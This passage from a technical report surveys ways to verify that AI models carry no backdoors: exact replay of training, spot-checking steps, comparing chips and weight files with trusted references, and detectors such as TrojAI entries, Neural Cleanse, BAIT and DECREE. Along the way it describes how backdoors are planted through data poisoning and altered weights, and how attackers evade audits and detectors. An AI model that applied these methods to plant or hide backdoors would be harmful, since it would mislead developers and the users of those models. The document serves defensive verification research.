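Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each layer. Rounding usually removes small differences between machines, but occasionally two machines' results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two 32-bit values and round differently. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a value was close to a midpoint, and the auditor copies that choice if its own result would have rounded the other way.

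The auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly on ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, for every pairing of the three processor types. It had to correct only about 20–25 values per step. In the prototype, training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long.

Storage was the weak point. The compressed log for ResNet-50 took up 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes over 50,000 small images. The finished model is about 92 megabytes.

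When a repeated run can match the original exactly, a judge can settle a dispute by repeating only one interval of training. Both parties hash their weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash is computed from the ones below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the weights. If they differ, the parties work down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the first interval where they disagree. With 100,000 saved points, this takes 17 comparisons. The auditor must still repeat the whole run beforehand.

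A dishonest trainer could log false rounding choices to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to plant a backdoor of their choice, because any model they could produce this way would still come from the declared data and settings. This argument seems right for so few corrections, but Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

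Badash and colleagues take the burden off the trainer by simulating the graphics processor, so the auditor only needs to know which chip the trainer used. They fed NVIDIA's matrix units chosen numbers to discover the order of addition, the internal precision and the rounding rules, then wrote a program that follows the same rules on an ordinary processor. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, the program's results matched the matrix units' results bit for bit.

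Simulating the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41–53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. A typical training step for Open-1B, the language model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, involves about as much arithmetic as 390,000 such multiplications, so simulating it on that computer would take around seven months. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model, and operations such as attention would need further work.

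A finished model's outputs are easier to reproduce than its training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing the original computation, if the operator records the type of hardware, the exact weights and how the work was divided among processors. The software must also avoid certain operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. This could help a developer confirm which encoder a remote service is running, but not how it was trained.

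### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn designed the training so that outsiders could replay any of the 80,957 pretraining steps and get exactly the same bits, whether they used NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or CPUs. It published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and the full weights every 100 steps.

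The arithmetic depends on RepOps, a Gensyn library that removes each source of difference by fixing a rule:

| What differs between machines | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Order of additions | The same fixed order everywhere |
| Multiplying and adding in one instruction or two | Always two, so the result is rounded twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Always zero, because Apple's graphics processors treat them that way |
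| Random numbers | Computed from the seed and a position, with no other state |
| Order of training examples | One sequence set by the seed, whatever the number of processors |
| Combining results from several machines | A fixed pairing that one machine can repeat in sequence |

To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 original processors one after another, adds up their results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the hash. The auditor needs the weights from just before that step. Since Gensyn published them only every 100 steps, checking a step in between presumably means replaying every step from the last published weights.

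Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times, but this depends on what one counts. With all 48 processors, their measurements were:

| Training set-up | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimised software, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

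The released model used the third set-up. Much of the hashing overhead should be avoidable, because the program currently moves the data off the graphics processors to hash it. The comparison at the same precision is less favourable. Partly because of the expense, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

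One H100 processor would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run, at the speed of the 8-bit version on a single eight-processor machine. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. The whole run can be audited, but Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have checked, so it is not known whether all of it has been. When Gensyn's own engineers restarted training after failures, the repeated steps gave the same hashes, which is some evidence of consistency.

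RepOps is proprietary, which brings back Thompson's problem. If the library contained a backdoor or an accidental fault that altered the training, every auditor who used it would reproduce the altered result. Gensyn has a commercial reason to want the library to work, because it developed RepOps to check work by untrusted suppliers in its market for computing power, but outsiders should not have to rely on that incentive.

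Wheeler's remedy would suit this case well. Someone could write a second library from the published rules, without using Gensyn's code, and use it to replay a sample of training steps. Because the rules determine every bit, two correct libraries should agree exactly. Until somebody does this, a matching replay shows that RepOps produces the same result twice, and the claim that the result follows from the declared training code depends partly on trusting Gensyn.

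### Checking only some of the steps

Suppose a producer trains an encoder honestly for 99,999 of 100,000 steps but swaps in backdoored weights at the remaining step. Only that step fails when replayed, because every later step starts from the swapped weights. If auditors replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 1% chance of including the one with the swap.

With $m$ altered steps and a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of all steps checked, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

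$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m$$

| Altered steps out of 100,000 | Chance of discovery when auditors check 1% | When they check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a producer who cheats throughout the run, for example by skipping work to save money. They will often miss an attacker who needs to cheat only once, because the chance of discovery is then just the share of steps checked.

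Volunteers also need to coordinate. If 80,957 people each picked one Open-1B step at random, they would check only about 63% of the steps, because many would pick the same ones. A public list of unchecked steps would solve this, as long as false reports of success did not remove steps from it. Auditors should choose steps after the producer has published all the hashes, so that the producer cannot put an alteration in a step it knows nobody will check.

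An auditor can improve the odds of catching tampering by looking for suspiciously large changes between each set of saved weights and the next. This comparison requires no training, and it would expose a crude swap. Choi and colleagues used such changes to decide which parts of a run to repeat. But they acknowledge that small changes to the weights can escape this test, and Fang and colleagues' forgeries are a reason not to let the size of a change determine what to check. If the producer might have planted a backdoor, only a complete replay is convincing evidence that they followed the declared process at every step.

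### A faithful replay of poisoned data

Even a complete replay would reproduce a backdoor that came from the declared data, and the auditor would correctly report a perfect match.

Very little poisoned data may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a subtler one might take more examples.

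Donaghy and colleagues cite this work to argue that approximate checks such as proof-of-learning can miss a backdoor. The work also shows a limit of their own method, because 250 documents would be fewer than one in a million of the 332 million in the Open-1B dataset, most of which are web pages. Gensyn relied on the filtering already applied to the original collections and added only a few simple filters. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit lets people be certain "which biases may be present", but somebody would have to notice the relevant documents.

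Image encoders are vulnerable too. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a backdoor in a CLIP-style model by poisoning 300 of the 3 million captioned pictures in Conceptual Captions. Repeating the training run exactly would also have reproduced the birthday-cake pattern that the OpenCLIP encoder apparently learned from the same collection.

Replay still limits what an attacker can do. A producer who used Liu and Zhang's method could not lie about the loss function, because the replay would fail. Someone who poisoned the data would have to leave the poisoned examples in a public dataset for as long as people could check the model. If a user later discovered a trigger, investigators could search that dataset for it and perhaps find the source.

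### Could anyone replay the training of a vision encoder?

No widely used vision encoder appears to come with everything needed for an exact replay. For most of them, the trouble starts with the data:

| Encoder | Training data | Can outsiders get exactly the same data? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures | No, OpenAI has not published them |
| Google's SigLIP 2 | WebLI, Google's collection from the web | No, Google has not published it |
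| OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B | A list of web links and captions | Unlikely, because pictures have changed or disappeared |
| OpenCLIP encoders trained on DataComp-1B | Links and captions, with a hash for each picture | Unlikely, though they can tell which pictures have changed |
| Encoders trained only on ImageNet | About 1.3 million pictures in a fixed archive | Yes, if they have access to the archive |

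Makers of image datasets often publish only links to the pictures because they don't have the right to redistribute them. LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew its large collections in December 2023 after researchers found links to child sexual abuse material, and later issued a cleaned version. Withdrawing them was right, but it means nobody can expect to obtain the exact set of pictures used to train the older encoders.

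Links also let attackers replace pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that web addresses in these lists had expired and were for sale. For about $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a smaller collection. That is the same share as in the attack on Conceptual Captions. A hash made when the list was compiled can expose a replaced picture but can't recover the original.

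OpenAI could in principle let an auditor replay CLIP's training in private. Choi and colleagues suggest using secure computers, so that the auditor can check the data without taking a copy. But OpenAI trained CLIP years before RepOps existed, on NVIDIA V100 processors, which belong to an older generation than those Badash and colleagues have simulated. Unless OpenAI kept unusually detailed records, even it may be unable to repeat the run exactly.

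A laboratory training a new encoder could plan for replay from the start, but it could not simply copy Open-1B's method. To replay a step on one processor, Open-1B's software handles a few pieces of text at a time and adds up their effects. CLIP's loss function compares every picture in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption, so the effect of one pair depends on all the others. A single processor would have to compute vectors for the whole batch and then go through it a second time. The laboratory would also need to decode and crop the pictures the same way in the replay, because different programs can turn the same compressed picture into slightly different pixels.

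Repeating the training of the photograph assistant's connector is more realistic. On one eight-processor machine, RepOps was 6.8 times slower than standard software with 8-bit numbers and 12.2 times slower with 16-bit numbers. If those figures held for LLaVA-1.5's 26-hour training run, a reproducible version would take one to two weeks, and an auditor with a similar machine could repeat all of it.

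The dataset for a connector is also small enough to search. If the maker of Wang and colleagues' backdoored connector had published a training run that others could replay, the data would have had to include the examples that taught it the planted sentence, and a search for repeated answers might well have found them. But the replay would start from the downloaded CLIP and Vicuna files, much as Thompson's victims started from an existing compiler, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in either of them.

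## Hardware trojan detection and comparison with a trusted reference

Repeating a training run requires the producer's data and code, which most developers will never get. Chip designers similarly can't repeat the manufacturing of their chips, so they compare the finished chip with something they trust, such as the design they sent to the factory or another chip they have taken apart and checked. Developers can compare model files far more precisely than anyone can compare chips, but often have nothing trustworthy to compare them with.

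### What a factory could add to a chip

Most companies that design chips have them made by another company, called a foundry. They send the foundry a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A digital layout consists mostly of standard cells, which are ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT. Filler cells occupy the gaps between them.

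A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single foundry employee with access to the design files could swap one cell for another, and the normal production process would build the change into the chips. An outsider who intercepted the file on its way to the foundry could do the same.

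*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a hardware trojan into a trigger and a payload. The trigger monitors signals inside the chip and activates the payload under very rare conditions. The payload does the damage, such as giving an ordinary program the operating system's privileges. A more complicated trigger is less likely to go off during testing, but it needs more circuitry, which makes the trojan easier to find by inspecting the chip.

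When Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, but counterfeit chips were already a known problem. In 2010, prosecutors charged the broker VisionTech with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for equipment such as train brakes and fighter jet radar.

### Testing rarely used signals

Manufacturers test chips by applying inputs and checking the outputs. Software generates these tests from the design, which doesn't include the trojan's gates, so the tests may never exercise them.

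A tester can still guess where an attacker would connect a trigger. Signals that are almost always 0 or almost always 1 are the obvious places, because a trigger activated by their rare values will seldom go off by accident. The tester can simulate the design to find these signals, then choose inputs that produce the rare values more often.

Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals to take their rare values at once, and random inputs produce each value 1% of the time. The chance of activating the trigger in any one test is

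$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$$

so random testing would take about 100 million tests on average. If better inputs produce each rare value 20% of the time, the chance rises to 0.0016 and the average falls to 625 tests. But an attacker who uses eight signals instead of four pushes it back up to about 390,000, and one who requires a particular sequence of events can make the search longer still.

### Comparing power use with known-good chips

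A trojan's extra gates can affect a chip's power use even while the trojan is waiting for its trigger. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to check chips that relies on such effects:

1. Take a few chips from a batch and measure their power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. Turn the measurements into a statistical fingerprint that allows for noise.
3. Take those few chips apart to confirm that they are authentic.
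4. Measure the remaining chips and look for any that don't fit the fingerprint.

A "golden chip" is one that engineers know to be free of malicious changes. Here the inspection destroys the golden chips, but engineers can still use the fingerprint for the rest of the batch.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method in simulations of encryption circuits, with trojans that took up between 1.4% and 0.01% of the circuit's area. It could detect trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, a trojan one ten-thousandth the size of the circuit would still have about 150 cells, whereas more recent trojans need between one and three.

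Researchers have since tried other signals. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues aim a signal at the chip and measure its reflection, which changes as the circuits inside switch. This lets them look for inactive trojans without opening the chip.

If the foundry put the same trojan in every chip, the fingerprint would include the trojan's effects, and only the third step could reveal it. The method therefore depends on how well people can inspect a chip.

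### Comparing the silicon with the layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested inspection on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. One of the researchers had designed the chips and had them manufactured. He couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so he edited their design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each file then differed from its chip in ten places.

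Other members of the group had to find the differences without knowing where they were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope and lined up the photographs with the layout. In four places, each chip had a logic cell where the edited file listed filler. A program found these by looking for vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright spots. In the other six places, the chip had a different logic cell from the one in the file. The program found these by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

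| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | False alarms | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 36 hours |

Overall, they found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

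Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same photographs in 2026. To reduce the effect of dirt and blur, they combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into one typical pattern of vias. They then scored the difference between two patterns as

$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{vias that line up}}{\text{all vias in both cells}}$$

For example, two OR cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which line up, score 0.25. With this measure, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier method missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell to 30 on the 90 nm chip and 91 on the 28 nm chip, and rose slightly to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the program misidentified bright specks as vias.

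The replacements in this experiment were random, but a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike. The 28 nm cell library has five pairs with different functions and identical via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one each. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that inverts a signal and one that passes it on unchanged. Sharper photographs would not help much if the vias really are in the same places.

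Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design, but not manufacture, a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three very similar ones in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The trojan has no trigger, so a functional test in which an ordinary program tries to read protected memory should reveal it.

Designers can avoid the problem by leaving the confusable cells out of their designs, so that any replacement looks different from the cell the layout calls for. This added only 0.013% to the area of the 28 nm processor. Making a layout resistant to trojans in general is much harder. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process. Even highly optimised layouts still had some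 exploitable weaknesses.

### Dopant changes and analog triggers

Becker and colleagues devised a trojan that leaves every wire and via in place. To make transistors, manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to regions of the silicon. A foundry can permanently set a cell's output to 1 or 0 by using the opposite type of dopant in parts of the cell. Ordinary optical inspection doesn't show the change.

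They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, working with layouts and simulations. An attacker normally has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of guessing one of its outputs. The trojan fixes all but $n$ bits of the generator's internal state, which raises the chance to 1 in $2^n$ for anyone who knows the fixed bits. With $n = 32$, there are about 4 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. The output still passed a standard set of randomness tests.

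The generator also checks itself each time it starts, by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. An attacker can pass this check by simulating different choices for the fixed bits until one gives the right checksum, which takes about 2 billion tries on average. The self-test still detects ordinary defects, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

If inspection can't distinguish a tampered chip from a clean one, nobody can confirm that a chip is golden, so comparisons that rely on golden chips have no confirmed reference. Some forms of electron microscopy make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using them across a whole chip to be extremely costly.

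Yang and colleagues designed A2 to escape functional tests and power measurements. It can be as small as a single added gate. Inside is a capacitor that gains charge each time a chosen wire switches and slowly loses it through leakage. If $V_0$ is the capacitor's voltage before a switch and $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage, each switch adds

$$\Delta V = \frac{C_{\text{unit}}\,(V_{DD} - V_0)}{C_{\text{unit}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

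where $C_{\text{main}}$ is the size of this capacitor and $C_{\text{unit}}$ that of a smaller one that delivers the charge. If the main capacitor is nine times the size of the small one, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes half the supply voltage after seven switches.

Ordinary programs rarely switch the chosen wire, so the charge leaks away. The attacker's program switches the wire rapidly until the voltage crosses a threshold, and the trojan then changes the bit that records whether the program is privileged. Yang and colleagues had a processor manufactured with A2 inside. The attack worked, and a varied set of benchmark programs did not trigger the trojan.

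Imaging would probably find A2, because A2 occupies space that is empty in the layout, and imaging found all 16 added cells in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) propose detecting analog trojans on the chip itself. But a foundry can tamper with on-chip detectors too, as Becker and colleagues had already pointed out.

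### What the comparison assumes

Comparing a chip with a trusted reference is convincing when four things are true:

1. A specification sets out what each part of the chip should be.
2. The tester has a trusted reference, which may be the layout itself or a golden chip.
3. Tampering leaves a difference that the tester can measure and distinguish from noise and normal manufacturing variation.
4. The tester can use the specification to judge whether a difference is harmless.

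A dopant change undermines the third condition and, as a result, the golden chip in the second. Even when all four conditions hold, the comparison can't find a trojan that the designer put in the layout. Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout is benign.

### Reading every weight

Model files meet the third condition better than any chip does. Imaging one of the four chips took at least 23 hours and destroyed it, whereas an ordinary laptop can hash the photograph assistant's encoder file in seconds. Unmodified copies of a file are identical, so an attacker can't pass off a change as manufacturing variation. Files have no equivalent of a dopant change either, because the hash covers every bit.

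When hashes differ because the format changed, a developer can compare the weights directly. For example, converting the assistant's encoder from 16 bits to 32 involves no rounding, so once the developer has matched up the matrices, every weight should equal the original exactly. For a compressed copy, the developer can compress the original the same way and compare the results, provided the publisher names the method and the method always gives the same output.

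A publisher's own account of a modification can also make comparison useful. If the publisher claims to have changed only a connector's last layer, the other layer should match the original exactly. If it has merged a rank-16 adapter into a language model, the difference between the new and old versions of each matrix should satisfy

$$\mathrm{rank}(W' - W) \le 16$$

apart from rounding errors. A larger difference, or a change in a matrix that the adapter was not supposed to touch, would be a good reason to reject the file. A backdoor could still be inside the declared change, as it was in Lelle's adapters. When possible, developers should get the adapter as a separate file, so that they can keep checking the language model against its published hash.

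### No layout for individual weights

Learned weights do not meet the first condition, because nobody can say that a particular weight in the connector should be 0.013 rather than 0.014. With a chip, an inspector who finds a NOR cell where the layout lists a NAND knows that something is wrong.

A model's architecture specification gives the number of layers, the size of each matrix and how the layers connect. Comparing a model file with this specification can reveal an extra layer, but it would miss a backdoored connector with the right matrix sizes. A description of the model's purpose, such as matching pictures with captions, applies to the whole network and doesn't determine any single weight.

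Training a second copy doesn't supply the missing reference unless the developer can replay the original run exactly. A foundry makes many chips from one layout, so untampered chips have the same cells in the same places. But the connector's middle units can be reordered without changing what it does, so nothing makes two untampered training runs put them in the same order if they start from different random weights.

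An independently trained connector would therefore probably have near-zero cosine similarity to the original, even if both were clean. The connector that Wang and colleagues backdoored with images is almost identical to its clean version, so a developer who picked the connector closest to the clean version would pick the backdoored one.

Researchers can use a collection of references instead of a single one, much as Agrawal and colleagues based their fingerprint on several chips. They train many clean and tampered models and look for statistical differences between the two groups. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. In that programme, analysing weights worked best on smaller models for which such reference sets were available, and became much less effective on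 large, complex ones. Training a few hundred small connectors for comparison might be affordable, but almost no one could afford to train a few hundred copies of CLIP.

### Distance between a parent and its derivative

When a publisher has fine-tuned an existing model, the obvious reference is its parent, and the developer can measure how far the weights have moved. One measure is cosine similarity. Another is the relative change,

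$$r = \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Wang and colleagues report both for the PandaGPT connectors they altered:

| Input used to plant the backdoor | Cosine similarity to the clean connector | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.998 | 0.064 |
| Audio | Above 0.97 | 0.238 |
| Text | Above 0.97 | 0.214 |

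The two measures convey almost the same information. If the weights keep the same overall size, then

$$\text{cosine similarity} = 1 - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

and a relative change of 0.238 corresponds to a similarity of 0.972. That sounds nearly identical, but the weights have moved by almost a quarter of their overall size. Wang and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the backdoors leave little trace in the weights. The argument is persuasive for the backdoor planted with images and weaker for the other two.

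A developer would need to know how far legitimate fine-tuning moves the same connector before calling any of these distances suspicious. How far it moves depends on the data, the length of training and the size of each training step, so no single threshold would suit every model.

Attackers can also keep the distance small on purpose. Wang and colleagues' training objective penalizes the squared difference between the altered and clean weights. A second penalty keeps the connector's output on ordinary inputs close to the original. If developers rejected any connector whose weights differed from the clean ones by more than some limit, an attacker could increase the first penalty until the file passed, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

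A large distance doesn't show tampering either. The MOSS-VL encoder began as SigLIP 2, and two companies have since trained it further, so nearly all of its weights have probably changed for legitimate reasons. In the chip experiment, a person could settle each of the 517 false alarms by looking at the photograph and the layout. But fully fine-tuning the assistant's connector could change all 21 million of its weights, and nobody can tell from a change of 0.0004 whether it improved the captions or helped to plant a false one.

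A clean parent encoder is more useful when the developer has a suspicious picture to run through both encoders. Without an example of the trigger, the developer learns little from comparing them.

### Which tamperers a comparison catches

Comparing a file with a trusted reference reliably detects when a redistributor has altered it and passed it off as the producer's own. This check is more dependable than any test for hardware trojans. It works however small the change is, and the developer doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

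A redistributor who openly publishes a fine-tuned version is much harder to catch, because the developer expects the weights to differ. The comparison can expose a false statement about which parts changed, but not what the changes are for.

Comparing a model with its official release can't catch a backdoor that was already in that release, whether the producer planted it or someone poisoned the training data. A chip designer has a layout from before the foundry was involved, but a developer who downloads a model usually has no earlier version that the producer didn't control.

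The only reference for the photograph assistant's connector and adapter is the file each publisher chose to release. The maker of a backdoored connector has no need to publish the clean version, so the attacker may be the only one who can calculate a figure such as 0.998.

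## Searching the weights for backdoors

A developer who has no clean version of a connector or encoder can still search the file for signs of a backdoor. This is the only check so far that tests the behaviour claim directly. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models, without running the suspect model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor. Both have worked well in some tests, but mostly on models quite unlike the parts of the photograph assistant.

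### How TrojAI tested detectors

Researchers often test a new detector on models they have backdoored themselves, so they may unintentionally tune it to their own attacks. The US intelligence research agency IARPA tried to address this problem with TrojAI, the programme covered in Reese and colleagues' final report.

The programme's test team trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, the team usually released some labelled models, so that competitors could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. Competitors submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The test team ran these on the hidden models, on machines with no network connection, and returned the scores. Competitors could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually learn about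 the hidden models from their scores, so the team held back another set of models to check for this.

The main metric in later rounds was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Weight analysis

A typical weight analysis has four steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some backdoored.
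2. Summarise each model's weights as a list of numbers, such as the mean, spread and largest values in each layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier judge them.

A team from the University of California San Diego found that some backdoors can be detected from the weights in an image classifier's last layer, and the reason is fairly clear. That layer has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the classifier label every picture "truck", the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and its weights usually add up to an unusually large total. A standard outlier test can detect that row.

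Other teams train the classifier to find the signs of a backdoor instead of specifying them in advance. One method subtracts the weights of a reference model, keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and fits a logistic regression to them. It scored 0.99 on image classifiers and 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text.

The order of a network's units is arbitrary, which makes it hard to compare individual weights across models. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the effect of this ordering. For small digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC for detecting backdoors from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and in one comparison on image classifiers fine-tuned from existing models, it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Models fine-tuned from the same parent already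 have their units in the same order, so the analyst can subtract the parent's weights and study what changed.

This helps anyone checking a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, because the parent model is public. However, the analyst would also need other fine-tuned copies, some of them backdoored, to learn which changes are suspicious. There is no public catalogue of these, so the analyst would have to make the backdoored copies and would then be looking only for attacks they had thought of.

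Weight analysis was less accurate on larger models, even when one team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs a few bigger changes that are easier to see. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from this trend, because larger models give the classifier more numbers to learn from but no more examples, and some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others.

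Even a correct detection gives the developer only a score. Without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does, the developer can't confirm the finding or demonstrate it to the publisher.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can provide that evidence. For an image classifier, an early method called Neural Cleanse works roughly like this:

1. Choose one of the classes as the possible target.
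2. Put a random pattern on a set of ordinary pictures.
3. Adjust the pattern step by step, using the model's gradients, until the model assigns nearly all the pictures to that class. Keep the pattern as small as possible.
4. Repeat for every other class.
5. Compare the sizes. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor that leads to it.

Getting a clean model to classify any picture as a truck takes a big change to the picture, such as covering much of it with a truck. If the model has a backdoor, a small sticker may be enough.

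The search takes a lot of computation. Models that detect several objects in a picture are especially slow to scan, because the trigger could affect any object and turn it into any class. In one TrojAI round with a 10-minute limit, Neural Cleanse and similar tools would have needed about 50 hours per model on average. ODSCAN, from a Purdue University team, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unlikely combinations of object and class early.

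The best reported scores for three rounds with image models show how the two approaches compare. The average file size for each round is its total storage divided by its number of models.

| TrojAI round | Average model file | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
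| Object detection, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis did at least as well on the smaller models but much worse in the last round. Model size is probably not the only reason. The first object-detection round used two architectures and a single dataset, which suits a classifier that learns from examples, whereas the later round mixed several datasets and more architectures. A developer checking one unfamiliar download faces conditions more like those of the later round.

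For language models, the Purdue team's tool, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply tends to complete that reply once its first word appears, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every word or word piece in the vocabulary as a possible first word, adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model keeps continuing with the same text. It had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models.

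The perfect score is limited evidence, because the hidden test set had only 12 models and every backdoor had a fixed reply. Later in the programme, the test team planted a backdoor that made a model answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement, worded differently each time. The final report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. BAIT would probably also miss the sentence planted by Wang and colleagues' altered connector, because their language model is clean and has not learned to complete it.

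Attackers can also train a backdoored model to resist trigger inversion. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of TrojAI, developed one such attack, GRASP, which keeps the backdoor working but changes how the model's output varies around the trigger, so that the gradients no longer lead the search to it.

### Why an encoder is harder to test

Neural Cleanse tests each class in turn, but an encoder has no classes. It outputs a vector, and the attacker's target could be the vector of any picture. The outlier test on the last layer doesn't work either, because an encoder has no row of weights for a class such as "truck".

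A developer could build a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, show why this is unreliable. They took an encoder with a backdoor whose target was a photograph of the digit one, and built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly score is above 2:

| Classifier built on the backdoored encoder | Has a class for the digit one? | Anomaly score | Flagged? |
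|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | Yes |
| Common objects | No | 1.23 | No |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | No |

The scan worked only when the classifier's classes included the attacker's target. A developer would have to guess that target in advance, and the photograph assistant has no fixed list of classes to scan.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues found a way to search without knowing the target, which relies on how similar a backdoored encoder makes the vectors of triggered pictures. They measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,024 different pictures:

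| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Their detector, DECREE, therefore looks for the smallest change that makes all pictures look alike to the encoder. The change consists of a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t$$

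where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. DECREE starts from a random mask and pattern, then adjusts both to solve

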